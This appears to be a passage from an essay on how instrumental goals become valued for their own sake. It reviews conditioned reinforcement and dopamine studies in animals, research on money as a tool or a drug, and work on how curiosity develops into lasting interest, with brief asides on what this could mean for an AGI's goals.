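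Illness can have the same effect. *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance* reports that rats kept working vigorously for a food that had made them sick if they hadn't tasted it since, while rats that had tasted it again worked much less. The rats that hadn't tasted it again resemble the hoarding agent, because the food had changed and they had not had the experience that would update its value. Burke and colleagues' rats had more opportunity to learn, since they kept getting the pellets until they refused them, yet they still worked for the cue. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for a stored value separate from the value of the food.

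Extinction is also less complete in animals than in the token example, where ten failures leave almost nothing of the original value. An animal that has stopped responding to a cue in one chamber often responds again in a different chamber, or in the same one after some time. It may have learned that the cue doesn't lead to food in that place at that time, without losing what it learned before. Rigoli notes that researchers haven't established whether conditioned reinforcers recover in this way. If they do, fading in one setting would be poor evidence that a value is permanently lost.

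Long training might protect a value too. Rats tend to keep doing an action they have practised for a long time even after its outcome is devalued, while rats with little practice stop. It is also unknown whether longer training does the same for conditioned reinforcers. If it does, the value someone places on number theory after ten years of study would be harder to undo than the value they place on it after a single course.

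### Cues that attract

Some animals are drawn to a food cue itself. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, studied two lines of rats, one that moves around energetically in unfamiliar places and one that doesn't. A lever slid into the cage for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere, whatever the rat had done. In a comparison of ten rats from each line, the energetic ones learned to run to the lever and the others to the tray. Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both.

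Flagel and colleagues then stopped the food and let the rats poke their noses into a hole to bring the lever back briefly. Rats from both lines did this more than control rats, for which the lever and food had come at unrelated times. The effect was larger in the energetic line, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.04). So the lever had value for both lines, and more for the rats that were drawn to it.

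Flagel and colleagues gave rats a dopamine-blocking drug during seven training sessions and withheld it in the eighth. The energetic rats had not learned to approach the lever, while the others went to the tray just as well as rats that had never had the drug. Rats apparently need normal dopamine to learn to be attracted to a cue, but not to learn that it predicts food.

In *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015) checked whether the attraction persists when the food loses its value. They trained 48 rats with a lever and sucrose, then made the sucrose sickening for half of them. In a test without sucrose, devaluation reduced visits to the place where the sucrose used to arrive, but it didn't reduce approaches to the lever. The reduction was almost entirely in the rats that had preferred the food location to begin with.

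However, the test covered a single session, and Morrison and colleagues analyzed only the first ten trials. The rats also had not tasted the sucrose since it made them sick. But visits to the food location fell, so at least some rats were using what they had learned about the sucrose. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) lists two other studies in which rats that approach the cue were less sensitive to devaluation, and one that disputes the finding. At most, these experiments show that the cue can keep attracting rats for a short time after the food loses its value.

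### Recent work on dopamine

Neuroscientists have long thought that dopamine carries the prediction error δ. Dopamine neurons first respond when an animal gets food, and as the animal learns, the response shifts to the cue that predicts the food. Two studies from 2025 support this view. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that stimulating part of the striatum in mice produced the pattern of dopamine activity that the rule predicts. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* reports that pairing a cue with direct stimulation of dopamine neurons gave the cue value, and that mice then worked for the cue. A burst of dopamine can evidently create a conditioned reinforcer, as it should if dopamine carries δ.

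The simple rule can't explain every loss of value, though. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (2024), researchers let animals eat as much as they wanted for half an hour and found that a food cue immediately produced a smaller dopamine response. The animals hadn't experienced the cue in the meantime, so the rule couldn't have lowered its value. To explain results like this, *Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain stores a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's current needs. When a need disappears, the cue loses that part of its value. An AGI built this way might lose its interest in number theory as soon as its programmers set the weight on curiosity to zero.

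Flagel and colleagues' recordings raise a different difficulty. The dopamine response shifted from the food to the lever, as expected, in five rats that approached the lever, but not in five that approached the tray, although both groups had learned equally well that the lever meant food. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (2026), a review, argues that this fits better with the theory that dopamine gives cues their pull than with the theory that it only carries a prediction error. Other brain chemicals also contribute. In *Activation of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons promotes the attribution of incentive salience*, Rakowski, King and colleagues (2026) increased the pull of reward cues in male rats by activating neurons that release acetylcholine.

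Drugs can also change how hard animals work for a cue without changing how hard they work for the reward. Leonard, Elam and colleagues (2025), in *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior*, gave nicotine to mice that were working for sucrose. The mice worked no harder when every payoff was sucrose. When they worked mainly for cues associated with sucrose, and got sucrose only occasionally, nicotine made them work harder, but only if they had been responding at a low rate before. Because the cues still sometimes led to sucrose, the study doesn't show that a cue can keep its influence without the reward.

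*Wanting what hurts* (Nguyen and Berridge, 2025) describes the most extreme example of a pull. Rats were put in a chamber with a metal rod that shocked them when they touched it. Whenever a rat came within two centimeters of the rod, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala, a region that helps give things motivational importance. Ordinary rats touched the rod a few times and then avoided it, averaging about 2 shocks a day over three days. In the two groups where the stimulation worked, rats averaged about 14 shocks a day and climbed over a barrier to get to the rod. Some of them would not work for the laser stimulation alone, so those rats weren't simply putting up with the shocks to get it.

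On the fourth day, Nguyen and Berridge turned the laser off but left the rod electrified. Contacts fell at once to about 22% of their earlier level in one group and under 15% in the other, and only the first group still touched the rod more often than ordinary rats did. On the fifth day they turned the laser back on, and most of the attraction returned. The attraction was strong enough to override pain, which is a clear case of dominance, but it showed hardly any persistence. However, the rats had only three days of training and got a shock every time they touched the rod, so attraction to a harmless object might take much longer to fade.

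## Money wanted for its own sake

Money is the standard example of a means that becomes an end. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people come to want money for its own sake, and Mill thought they often want to have it more than they want to spend it.

This was awkward for Mill, who was arguing that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire. He answered that someone who loves money wants it as a part of happiness, as other people want music or health. Money has helped them get so many things that they now associate it with happiness, and having it makes them happy. The philosopher G. E. Moore, in a chapter called *Hedonism*, accused Mill of a "naked and glaring contradiction," since Mill can't hold both that people desire only pleasure and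 that some of them desire money for itself. Moore has a point, but the dispute matters little here, because both descriptions allow that a person can want money without thinking about what it will buy.

In Mill's account, people come to desire money for its own sake because they associate it with the things it buys. This desire keeps growing while the desires it used to serve fade, and in some people it becomes stronger than every other desire. Mill's evidence, though, came from introspection and from watching other people. He also saw that habit can keep someone pursuing a thing they no longer desire, so a merchant who still goes to the office at eighty may be acting from love of money or just from habit.

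### A reward with many supports

The behaviorist B. F. Skinner gave a more definite account in 1953. As the psychologists Stephen Lea and Paul Webley explain it in *Money as tool, money as drug* (2006), money is a generalized reinforcer, meaning a conditioned reinforcer that has accompanied many different rewards. Unlike a token that has only ever bought food, money should keep its appeal after a large meal, because someone who has just eaten may still be cold or bored, and money helps with those problems too.

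Suppose a banknote is worth 0.3 to someone for food, 0.3 for heating and 0.3 for entertainment, or 0.9 in total. If she completely loses her appetite, the note is still worth 0.6. An experimenter who devalued only the food would find her still working for money, and might wrongly conclude that she wanted it for its own sake. A proper devaluation test would have to remove everything that money can buy. That doesn't happen in everyday life, where a banknote, unlike the token in the broken machine, hardly ever fails.

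Money also protects people from things they fear. In a commentary published with Lea and Webley's article, Simon Kemp and Randolph Grace recall a 1953 experiment in which dogs learned to jump over a hurdle to avoid an electric shock. The dogs kept jumping long after the experimenters had stopped the shocks. Like the hoarding agent, they never found out about the change. Kemp and Grace suggest that some workaholics similarly work to avoid a poverty they have never experienced. If so, they could work this way all their lives and still want money only as a means of avoiding poverty.

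### Points and chocolates

Christopher Hsee, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for situations where people pursue a means at the expense of what it gets them. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) studied the effect of a "medium", their term for something like points or money that people receive right after their effort and then trade for something they want.

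AcaWiki's *Medium maximization*, an online summary of the paper, describes one of the experiments. Students could work for six minutes and get vanilla ice cream, or for seven minutes and get pistachio. About three quarters chose the shorter task and the vanilla. Another group earned 60 points for the short task or 100 for the long one. They could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, or 100 for pistachio. More than half of this group chose the longer task and the pistachio, although the work and the ice cream were the same as before.

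Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage, because 100 points looks better than 60 whatever the points buy. They found two other illusions. A medium can make an uncertain outcome look certain, as when a worker is sure to get the points but unsure what they will be worth. It can also make shrinking returns look steady. Someone who earns ten points for every minute of work may not notice that each extra ten points buys less than the last. Spiller and Ariely (2020) cite the study as evidence that a medium draws people's attention away from what they will eventually consume.

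But the students did not want points for their own sake. They had only just heard of the points and traded them for ice cream as soon as they could. Some may have reasoned that if pistachio cost more points, it was probably better ice cream. To show that students wanted points for their own sake, an experimenter would have to offer points that nobody could redeem and see whether students still worked the extra minute. The experiment does show how easily people can pursue a number in place of a goal, even when the goal is only a few minutes away.

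Ten years later, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Overearning*, asked whether people earn more than they can use. This is hard to establish in real life, because someone with plenty of money may be saving for retirement, emergencies or their children. The experiment removed these reasons. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013), participants listened to pleasant piano music at a computer and could press a key to interrupt it with a noise like sawing wood. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 noises, and low earners one for every 120. After five minutes the earning stopped, and participants had another five minutes to eat. They knew from the start that they couldn't take any chocolates home. They also knew that their only objective was to make themselves as happy as possible, according to the description of the method in Bownds's blog post *Overearning*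 (2013).

The high earners earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. The Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* reports that a separate group of people, asked how many chocolates they would need to feel satisfied, favored four. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people work until they are tired rather than until they have enough, and so work about the same amount whatever they are paid. The averages imply that the high earners listened to roughly 210 noises and the low earners to roughly 300, so the amounts of work were somewhat less similar than that conclusion suggests. But the high earners continued far beyond the 80 noises they needed to earn four chocolates.

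Two further experiments suggest why participants kept working. In one, participants earned jokes, and the computer then showed them every joke they had earned within three minutes. The best number was about 6.6, because any more went by too fast to enjoy. Participants earned 11.3. Those who were first asked to think about how many jokes they wanted earned only 6.9 and were happier at the end. In the other experiment, some participants received a message after their twelfth chocolate that they had reached the limit. They could still listen to the noise, but they worked less than participants without a limit and were also happier.

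If people had wanted to earn for its own sake, asking them how many jokes they would enjoy shouldn't have made much difference. And if they had liked the work, the limit wouldn't have made them cut back. It seems more likely that they weren't thinking about the goal, which looks more like Mill's habit than his love of money. The joke experiment also makes it harder to argue that participants were saving extras in case they wanted more later, because extra jokes spoiled the ones they had.

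Hsee does not claim that the results apply directly to real life. The rewards were chocolates and jokes, and participants had nothing else to do but listen to music for five minutes. People who earn money for forty years have many more chances to ask themselves how much they need.

### Tool or drug?

Money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for people to have evolved an instinct for it. Lea and Webley compared two explanations for why it still motivates people so strongly. According to the Tool Theory, people want money only because they can exchange it for other things, and only to the extent that they can. According to the Drug Theory, money also works like saccharin, which tastes sweet but does not provide the energy that made a liking for sweetness useful to our ancestors. Lea and Webley suggest that money similarly triggers instincts for trading favors and for playing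 with small objects, even when there is no real trade or game. They think money is both a tool and a drug.

Much of their evidence concerns behavior that would be strange if money were only a tool. When prices rise, people pay too much attention to the number on a banknote and too little to what it will buy, a mistake economists call money illusion. In a study by Lea, people remembered Britain's old coins as larger than the identical coins under their new decimal names. In 1983, the replacement of the pound note with a coin caused an outcry in the British press. Young British adults thought it wrong to give their mothers money as a present, though people often accept a gift certificate for a fixed sum.

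These findings suggest that people don't treat money purely as a neutral instrument, but few of them have much to do with wanting money for its own sake. Remembering a coin as too large isn't a desire, and a mother who would rather have a scarf than cash of the same value evidently doesn't find cash irresistible.

Several commentators accepted that money has some emotional value of its own but rejected Lea and Webley's explanation. George Ainslie asked what trading favors or playing with objects could have to do with the apparent size of coins. He proposed that people enjoy winning money because it is scarce and useful, which makes it a good prize. Some of his acquaintances admitted they were tempted to drive farther for cheaper gasoline than the savings justified, because finding it was satisfying. If Ainslie is right, the thrill depends on money being useful, so it should fade, after a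 lag, once money is no longer useful. Sanabria (2006) argued that conditioning explains money's value more clearly than instincts do. This seems right, since Skinner's account relies only on a kind of learning that rats also have.

The psychologist Adrian Furnham doubted that the theory makes testable predictions. He also noted that money is often a weak incentive at work, and that many people associate it with worry. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) similarly argues that the distinction between tools and drugs is too coarse to tell us much about money. Walsh (2006) objected that Lea and Webley do not allow for the possibility that someone has good reasons to value money for its own sake.

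Kemp and Grace suggested a test. Frequent-flyer points buy little except flights, so they are worse tools than money, but they accumulate in an account in much the same way. If money is partly a drug, people should overvalue the points. In a British study, people would pay about £23 for 100 air miles worth £7 to £12. New Zealanders in another study would pay a median of NZ$50 for 1,000 points worth about NZ$12.50 in cheap tickets. These results fit the Drug Theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that most people don't know what a point is worth.

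### What brain scans can show

Lea and Webley also cite a 2004 brain-imaging study by Samuel McClure and colleagues, who offered people money either immediately or later. Offers of immediate money activated brain areas associated with immediate reward. The money was a voucher for an online bookshop, so even people who got it immediately would wait days for a book. Lea and Webley argue that the brain should not have responded this way if money were only a tool for getting something later.

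An immediate response to a book voucher doesn't show that a person wants the voucher for its own sake, because a prediction of reward can also produce an immediate response. The person's brain may respond to the voucher as an animal's dopamine neurons respond to a food cue, because earlier vouchers led to books.

Other imaging studies have found that the prospect of money activates some of the same dopamine pathways as drugs and other rewards. This is good evidence of attachment, since money has no value until people learn what it is for. It doesn't show that money and food have the same kind of value, because a scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons, and neighboring neurons may be responding to different things. A scan taken while money can still buy things also can't show whether people would go on valuing it if it couldn't. To find that out, researchers would have to scan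 people before their money became worthless and again long afterwards.

Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe, two other commentators, suggest that each of Lea and Webley's two theories may be true of a different part of the brain. The striatum would store a value for money by temporal-difference learning, while the prefrontal cortex would work out what money is worth for the person's current goals. If so, someone could know that they have enough money and still feel drawn to earn more.

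### Reasons to keep more than enough

People who keep accumulating money they will never spend seem to be the best evidence that money can be wanted for its own sake, though they may have other reasons for accumulating it.

Caution is an obvious reason to keep accumulating money. Nobody knows how long they will live or what their medical care will cost, so even a large fortune might be needed. This explains a lot of ordinary saving, but it becomes less convincing as the fortune grows, because a woman who can already pay for three hundred years of nursing care isn't protecting herself by saving for another year.

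Status has no such ceiling, because there is usually someone richer. Furnham notes that people's satisfaction with their pay depends more on how it compares with other people's than on the amount. Kevin Kniffin cites work by the economist Robert Frank, who found that high performers in close-knit firms earn less than one would expect from their performance. Frank argues that they accept lower pay in return for being at the top of the group. If so, they are giving up money for status, as one would expect if money were partly a means to status. Lea and Webley themselves treat the pursuit of status through money as an extended form of tool use. But status can't explain why someone would hide a fortune, since people can't admire wealth they don't know about.

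The wish to keep options open is the hardest explanation to rule out, because unspent money always leaves people free to choose what to buy later. Joseph Agassi argued that most people want the range of things they could buy rather than the money itself. Siegfried Dewitte cited experiments in which people gave up their favorite choice to show that they were in charge, or preferred a larger set of options for its own sake. He thinks that money appeals to a need for independence from other people, which would explain why someone might value savings they never expect to use.

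One could separate these motives by offering a trade to a rich saver whose wealth nobody else knew about. She would hand over her fortune, and a trustee she trusted completely would secretly pay for anything she wanted for the rest of her life, and for any bequests, up to the same total. If she cared only about security and options, she should be indifferent to the trade. If she refused because she wanted to have the money, that would be good evidence that she wanted it for its own sake.

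Misers are the people most likely to refuse to give up money for other goods. The sociologist Georg Simmel wrote in 1900 that for the miser, money is at the center of existence and all other goods are at the edge. Such a person would want money for its own sake and also want it more than anything else. But most of what people believe about misers comes from literature and psychoanalysis. Lea and Webley found some support in clinical research for a link between miserliness and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and found that clinical psychologists have made little use of the idea of money addiction. Someone with a compulsion may feel unable to part with money even if they don't value it much.

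Two other commentators, David Booth and Paul Bouissac, think that misers are following an inherited tendency to hoard. Laboratory rats will hoard blocks of wood, which they can't eat. If Booth and Bouissac are right, hoarding is itself rewarding, and an innate drive still sustains the miser's love of money.

### When money becomes worthless

When a government withdraws a currency or inflation destroys it, the notes can no longer buy anything, which is close to a natural devaluation test. People who wanted the currency only as a tool should lose interest when they hear the news. People who wanted it because of a stored value should lose interest gradually, as they experience the notes being worthless, and people who wanted it for its own sake should go on wanting it.

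Lea and Webley report that when a currency loses its value, people for the most part lose interest in it "precipitately," as the Tool Theory predicts. In Latin American and African countries with decades of high inflation, people stopped wanting the local currency and tried to get dollars. When the rouble collapsed after the end of the Soviet Union, much of the Russian economy went back to barter, while people in Central Europe used dollars and Deutschmarks, which were easier to get there. Lea and Webley take the continuing demand for dollars as a sign that people remain attached to money in general. But dollars still bought things, so people who wanted money only as a means would also have wanted them.

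The loss of interest is rarely complete. Lea and Webley mention anecdotes about people who hold on to old or foreign money for no apparent reason. But keeping an old banknote takes no effort, and people may want a souvenir or hope to sell it one day. It would be stronger evidence that people want money for its own sake if they worked to earn more money they couldn't spend, but the anecdotes are only about keeping it. Ascoli and McCabe cite experiments in which people kept trading with money while it was losing its value, but they point out that the trades were still worth making.

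When inflation is slow, by contrast, people keep responding to the face value of money even as it buys less, which is called money illusion. This resembles a stored value that experience has not yet corrected. It isn't good evidence that people want money for its own sake, because they often try to account for prices but do it badly.

The test has a serious gap because people whose currency becomes worthless nearly always have another one, or expect to, so they still associate money in general with what it can buy. Nobody has observed what happens to the love of money in a person who can never again buy anything with money of any kind.

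There is therefore strong evidence for attachment but weak evidence for persistence. People have mostly stopped wanting money once it could no longer buy things, and in the cases where they still want it, it still can. The evidence for dominance comes from misers, whom researchers have hardly studied, and from the chocolate earners, who gave up some happiness but cut back when someone asked them to think or set a limit. Money is also an unusual case because it is useful for almost any goal a person might have. Number theory is useful for very few, so an insurance worker who still spends her Sundays on it must be getting something from the work that people don't need to get from money in order to want it.

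## How curiosity turns into lasting interest

Number theory may satisfy the insurance worker's curiosity. But curiosity often ends when the answer arrives. Someone asked to name the longest river in Africa may badly want to know the answer, then forget about rivers a second after hearing it. The insurance worker has learned thousands of answers about prime numbers and still wants more. Psychologists often distinguish curiosity, a passing wish to close a particular gap in knowledge, from interest, a lasting tendency to return to a subject. To explain why she spends her Sundays on number theory, we need to know how repeated curiosity could turn into lasting interest.

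### Wanting to know for no practical reason

In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would take mechanical puzzles apart over and over, even though nobody gave them food for it. This is some of the best evidence that people are not curious only because they have learned that information is useful. If they were, curiosity would be one more means that had gained value, like a chimpanzee's token. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) traces the phrase "intrinsic reward" to observations like Harlow's.

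Harlow and Robert Butler later kept monkeys in dim quarters and let them open a door to look into the next room. According to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure, monkeys quickly learn to solve puzzles for such a view. The sight of a toy train was a strong incentive, and the sight of a bowl of fruit was a weaker one. If the monkeys had learned to look around only because looking leads to food, the fruit should have attracted them more than the train. A monkey in a dim cage may welcome any change, but a dislike of monotony would itself be a built-in reason to explore.

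Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka tested whether monkeys want information that they can't use. The monkeys were about to get either a small or a large reward and couldn't change which. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes how the monkeys chose among three targets. One target always led to a cue that revealed the size of the reward, another did so half the time, and the third never did. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and preferred the second to the third. Birds will even accept less reward for this kind of advance information.

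Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded neurons in the lateral habenula, a brain region that helps signal prediction errors. The neurons responded differently to the same cue depending on which target the monkey had chosen. This makes sense if information is itself a reward. If finding out is worth 1, a monkey that chose the first target expects 1 and gets 1, so the informative cue brings no error. A monkey that chose the second expects only 0.5, so the same cue brings an error of +0.5. The review *To know or not to know?* adds that the dopamine neurons that represent the value of food and water also represent the value of information, and that monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain.

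*The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* credits another explanation to Iigaya and colleagues. A monkey that learns early that a large drink is coming can enjoy looking forward to it, and the pleasant surprise may add to that enjoyment. On this view, the monkey wants the news because it makes the wait more pleasant, not because it values information itself. *The value of what's to come* supports this with brain scans of people, which showed separate signals for the pleasure of anticipation and for expected reward. The habenula recordings fit both explanations, so the preference for advance information is weaker evidence of curiosity than it first appears.

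The anticipation theory has more trouble explaining curiosity about magic tricks, where there is no drink to look forward to and the secret has no practical use. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested whether people would risk pain to satisfy their curiosity. According to The Psychologist, hungry volunteers saw either a magic trick or a picture of tempting food, then a lottery wheel showing the odds of a gamble. Winning gave them a better chance of learning how the trick worked, or of eating the food, at the end of the experiment. Losing made them more likely to get a mild but unpleasant electric shock. People were willing to gamble for the secret of a trick as well as for food, and the striatum was active in both kinds of decision.

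People also want to know how an option they rejected would have worked out, even though the answer may only make them regret their choice, as Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) explain in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*. Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) found in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* that people were drawn to unfamiliar options even when familiarity had nothing to do with the payoff.

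These studies show that adults want information they can't use, but they don't show that the desire is innate. Adults have had decades in which answers proved useful or impressed other people, so information could be a generalized reinforcer like money. The brain scans don't settle this, since money activates reward areas too. The animal evidence is more persuasive, and an untrained learner also needs something to make it explore. Together these make a good case that curiosity is partly innate, though experience probably adds a good deal to it.

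### From one answer to the next

*A reward-learning framework of knowledge acquisition* (Murayama, 2022) proposes that curiosity builds an interest through the same kind of learning that gives value to tokens. In this account, a person first notices a gap in her knowledge, as when the student in her required course wonders whether there is a largest prime number. She expects the answer to be rewarding, so she looks for it. Finding it is rewarding, and if the reward is greater than she expected, the prediction error raises her estimate of how rewarding the next answer in number theory will be.

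This rule can't make an interest grow indefinitely. Suppose she expects an answer to be worth 0.2 and it turns out to be worth 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, her estimate rises to 0.28. More answers like this one will raise it further, but it will level off at 0.6, where the answers are no better than she expects. Her interest will keep growing only if something else changes.

Murayama proposes that gaining knowledge itself increases interest, and calls this a "self-boosting effect." Bardach and Murayama's *The role of rewards in motivation* describes three ways this can happen. Knowledge reveals new gaps, so a student who learns that there are infinitely many primes may start to wonder how they are spaced. It also helps her see why a result matters, which makes the next result more valuable to her. And it makes her more capable, so she can understand harder material with less effort.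 Eating, by contrast, satisfies hunger without creating an appetite for more advanced food.

In 2006, the educational psychologists Suzanne Hidi and Ann Renninger described four phases in the development of interest. In the first, something catches a person's attention, such as a surprising proof in a lecture. In the second, her attention lasts but depends on outside support, such as a good teacher or well-chosen problems. In the third, she begins to return to the subject without prompting and to ask her own questions. By the fourth, she has a well-developed interest that can survive long periods of frustration. Hidi and Renninger think an interest can stall or disappear at any phase if nothing supports it.

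Murayama's account explains why the early phases are fragile. A beginner doesn't know enough to think of many questions and hasn't yet learned to expect much reward from the answers, so one dull week may be enough to stop her. Someone in the fourth phase has many questions and has found the answers rewarding for a long time.

The evidence for this account is limited. People who know more about a subject tend to be more interested in it, but the interest may have come first, as with Allport's correlation between ability and interest. A better test would be to teach randomly chosen people part of a subject and check months later whether they had returned to it more often than people who had learned something else.

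Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, criticize the common practice of explaining exploration by a "need for competence," a basic motive to master one's surroundings. They call this the black-box problem, because the motive is supposed to cause the behavior but nobody has specified how it works. Allport had the same problem when he explained lasting motives by the purposive nature of man. Murayama and Jach point out that an agent built only to seek rewarding information would explore constantly and keep adding to its knowledge. An observer might say that it had a need for competence or a deep interest in its subject, although no part of the agent represents either one.

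They admit that their alternative also leaves something unexplained. It assumes that the agent seeks rewarding information, without settling whether the reward depends on novelty, uncertainty or how much the agent's beliefs change. The warning is still useful. Saying that the insurance worker's curiosity became an interest, and that the interest now drives her, only describes her. To explain her behavior, we would need to know what she has stored, what rewards her now and what would happen if the rewards stopped.

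On Murayama's account, her interest has lasted because the rewards never stopped. There are always more questions about primes, and each good answer brings a new reward. This explains well how an attachment can become strong and last for decades, but it doesn't show that the attachment would survive without the rewards. Testing that would require removing her pleasure in finding things out while leaving everything else unchanged. If her estimate follows the ordinary rule, it would then fall with every theorem that gave her no pleasure. Depression may be the closest natural case, since depressed people often lose interest in things they used to love. But it also affects energy, sleep and concentration, so it is a poor test.

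### When a means feels like an end

Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018), in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, propose that people experience an activity as its own end when they perceive the activity and its goal as a single thing. They call this means-ends fusion. Fishbach and Woolley, in *The structure of intrinsic motivation*, give the example of a stroll in the park. Someone out for a stroll would find it odd to be asked what it was for, while someone crossing the same park to get to work could easily answer. Fusion is a matter of degree, and most paid work falls between these two cases.

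Kruglanski and colleagues list four things that strengthen the fusion of an activity with its goal: the two occur together repeatedly, they resemble each other, the goal follows the activity quickly, and each is linked only to the other. A student who gets a small thrill from each proof meets several of these conditions, because the thrill comes immediately and often, and she may not get it from anything else. Her degree, by contrast, is years away, and she could get it by taking other courses.

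The best experiments concern timing. *It's about time* reports five studies that compared immediate and delayed rewards. In one, as Fishbach and Woolley describe it, people read a book excerpt and expected a bonus either right away or in a month. Those who expected the immediate bonus enjoyed the reading more and were more likely to continue it in their free time. Earlier rewards made people link the activity and the reward more closely, and this link accounted for the effect on enjoyment. The timing didn't change how important people thought the outcome was, and its effect was separate from that of the reward's size.

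Other studies suggest that additional goals weaken the link. Children aged three to five ate less of a food when someone told them it would help them learn to read or count. At West Point, the American military academy, cadets who wanted both to develop themselves and to get a better job were less likely to graduate and become officers than cadets who wanted only to develop themselves. The cadets weren't assigned their motives at random, so other differences between them might explain the result.

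Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, make the idea of a link mathematically precise. Flow is the state of being completely absorbed in an activity. They propose that it depends on the mutual information between the means M and the end E, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

I(M;E) = Σ p(m,e) log₂ [p(m,e) / (p(m)p(e))]

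The sum runs over every combination of a means m and an outcome e, and p stands for probability. Suppose a player hits a moving tile half the time. If every hit wins a prize and every miss wins nothing, the mutual information is 1 bit. If a hit wins 90% of the time and a miss wins 10% of the time, it falls to about 0.53 bits. If a coin toss decides the prize, the mutual information is 0, because hitting the tile doesn't change the chance of winning. In five experiments with several activities, Melnikoff and colleagues found that people felt more flow, paid more attention and enjoyed themselves more when the mutual information was higher.

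These experiments show that a reward can change how an activity feels, and that the change depends on how closely the activity and the reward are linked. They are weaker evidence about what people want for its own sake. Fishbach and Woolley count a gambler as intrinsically motivated if each pull of the lever thrills him, even though he is after the money. But he would probably lose interest in a machine that could never pay out. His gambling feels like an end but still depends on a further reward, so an activity can be fused with its reward without being wanted for its own sake.

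The people who kept reading without further pay come closer to showing lasting interest, but they read only briefly, on one occasion. Fishbach and Woolley also cite a study in which people who had been paid to exercise continued to exercise more after the payments stopped, and suggest that the payments may have increased intrinsic motivation. Habit or the benefits of being fitter might also explain this.

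### Rewards that weaken an interest

Rewarding people for an activity does not always make them like it more, and may make them like it less. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci reported an experiment in which students worked on block puzzles in three sessions. He paid some of them for solving puzzles in the second session. In the third, when the pay had stopped, those students spent less of their free time on the puzzles than they had in the first.

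Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found something similar in 1973 with young children who already liked to draw. They promised some of the children a "Good Player Award" for drawing. Later, when no award was on offer, those children drew much less than children who hadn't received one. Children who got the award as a surprise did not lose interest, so the loss came from drawing in order to get the award, not from receiving it.

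The learning rule from the token example doesn't predict this. Suppose drawing is worth 0.5 to a child and the award adds another 0.5. Her estimate rises toward 1 while the awards continue and falls back toward 0.5 when they stop, but it should never drop below 0.5. Lepper and colleagues proposed that the children looked back on their own behavior and concluded that they had been drawing for the award. Deci came to think that rewards make people feel controlled. Fusion theory holds that the award gave drawing a second purpose and so weakened its link to the first. A fourth possibility is that drawing without an award seems dull compared with drawing for one. All four explanations require more than a stored value that tracks reward.

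Later researchers disagreed about how common the effect is. Bardach and Murayama cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. In 1999, Deci and colleagues concluded that rewards reduce intrinsic motivation in many circumstances, as measured by how people spend free time and how interested they say they are. They also accept that some rewards, such as praise that makes people feel competent, can help. In 2001, Judy Cameron and colleagues concluded that rewards for performing well increase intrinsic motivation or leave it unchanged.

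Fishbach and Woolley think that rewards rarely do harm at work, where people expect to be paid. In one of their studies, online workers who heard that a task came with a bonus expected to enjoy it less, but they enjoyed it more. Fishbach and Woolley also describe a 2017 study by Goswami and Urminsky in which any loss of effort was brief.

Bardach and Murayama try to reconcile these findings by looking at when the reward comes. A bored student may need a gold star to start learning, which can then become rewarding in itself. A student who is already absorbed doesn't need the star, and it may distract her from the pleasure of finding things out. This fits both the children who liked to draw and the number theorist, who began with no interest to lose. Deci and other self-determination theorists reject part of this account. They accept that people can come to adopt an outside goal as their own,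 but deny that such motivation ever turns into enjoyment of the activity for its own sake.

Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is little direct evidence for the change they describe. Their account also risks fitting any result, because researchers could decide after the fact that a reward that helped came early and one that hurt came late. To avoid this, they would have to measure people's interest first, assign rewards at random, and follow everyone for months after the rewards ended. Most existing experiments are much shorter. They do show that people who do something as a means to a reward may end up caring about it less.

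### Boredom and abandoned interests

Curiosity also fades as its object becomes familiar. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes an experiment in which rats got used to the level of complexity in their surroundings and became bored. Something slightly more complex made them curious again, but something much too complex confused them, and they avoided it. This is close to what Woodworth said about easy and impossible tasks. It also shows how exploration differs from hunger. As the psychologist Robert White argued, an exploring animal isn't trying to restore a fixed bodily balance.

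A subject can hold someone's interest only if it keeps supplying problems a little beyond what she can already do. Number theory does this for some people for life, whereas a trivia question usually leaves nothing more to find out once it is answered. People may also lose interest because they wrongly believe they understand a subject and so no longer notice the gaps in their knowledge. Boredom is a problem for the view that early curiosity will fix an agent's goals, because whatever rewards curiosity most at the beginning is likely to be the first thing to stop rewarding it.

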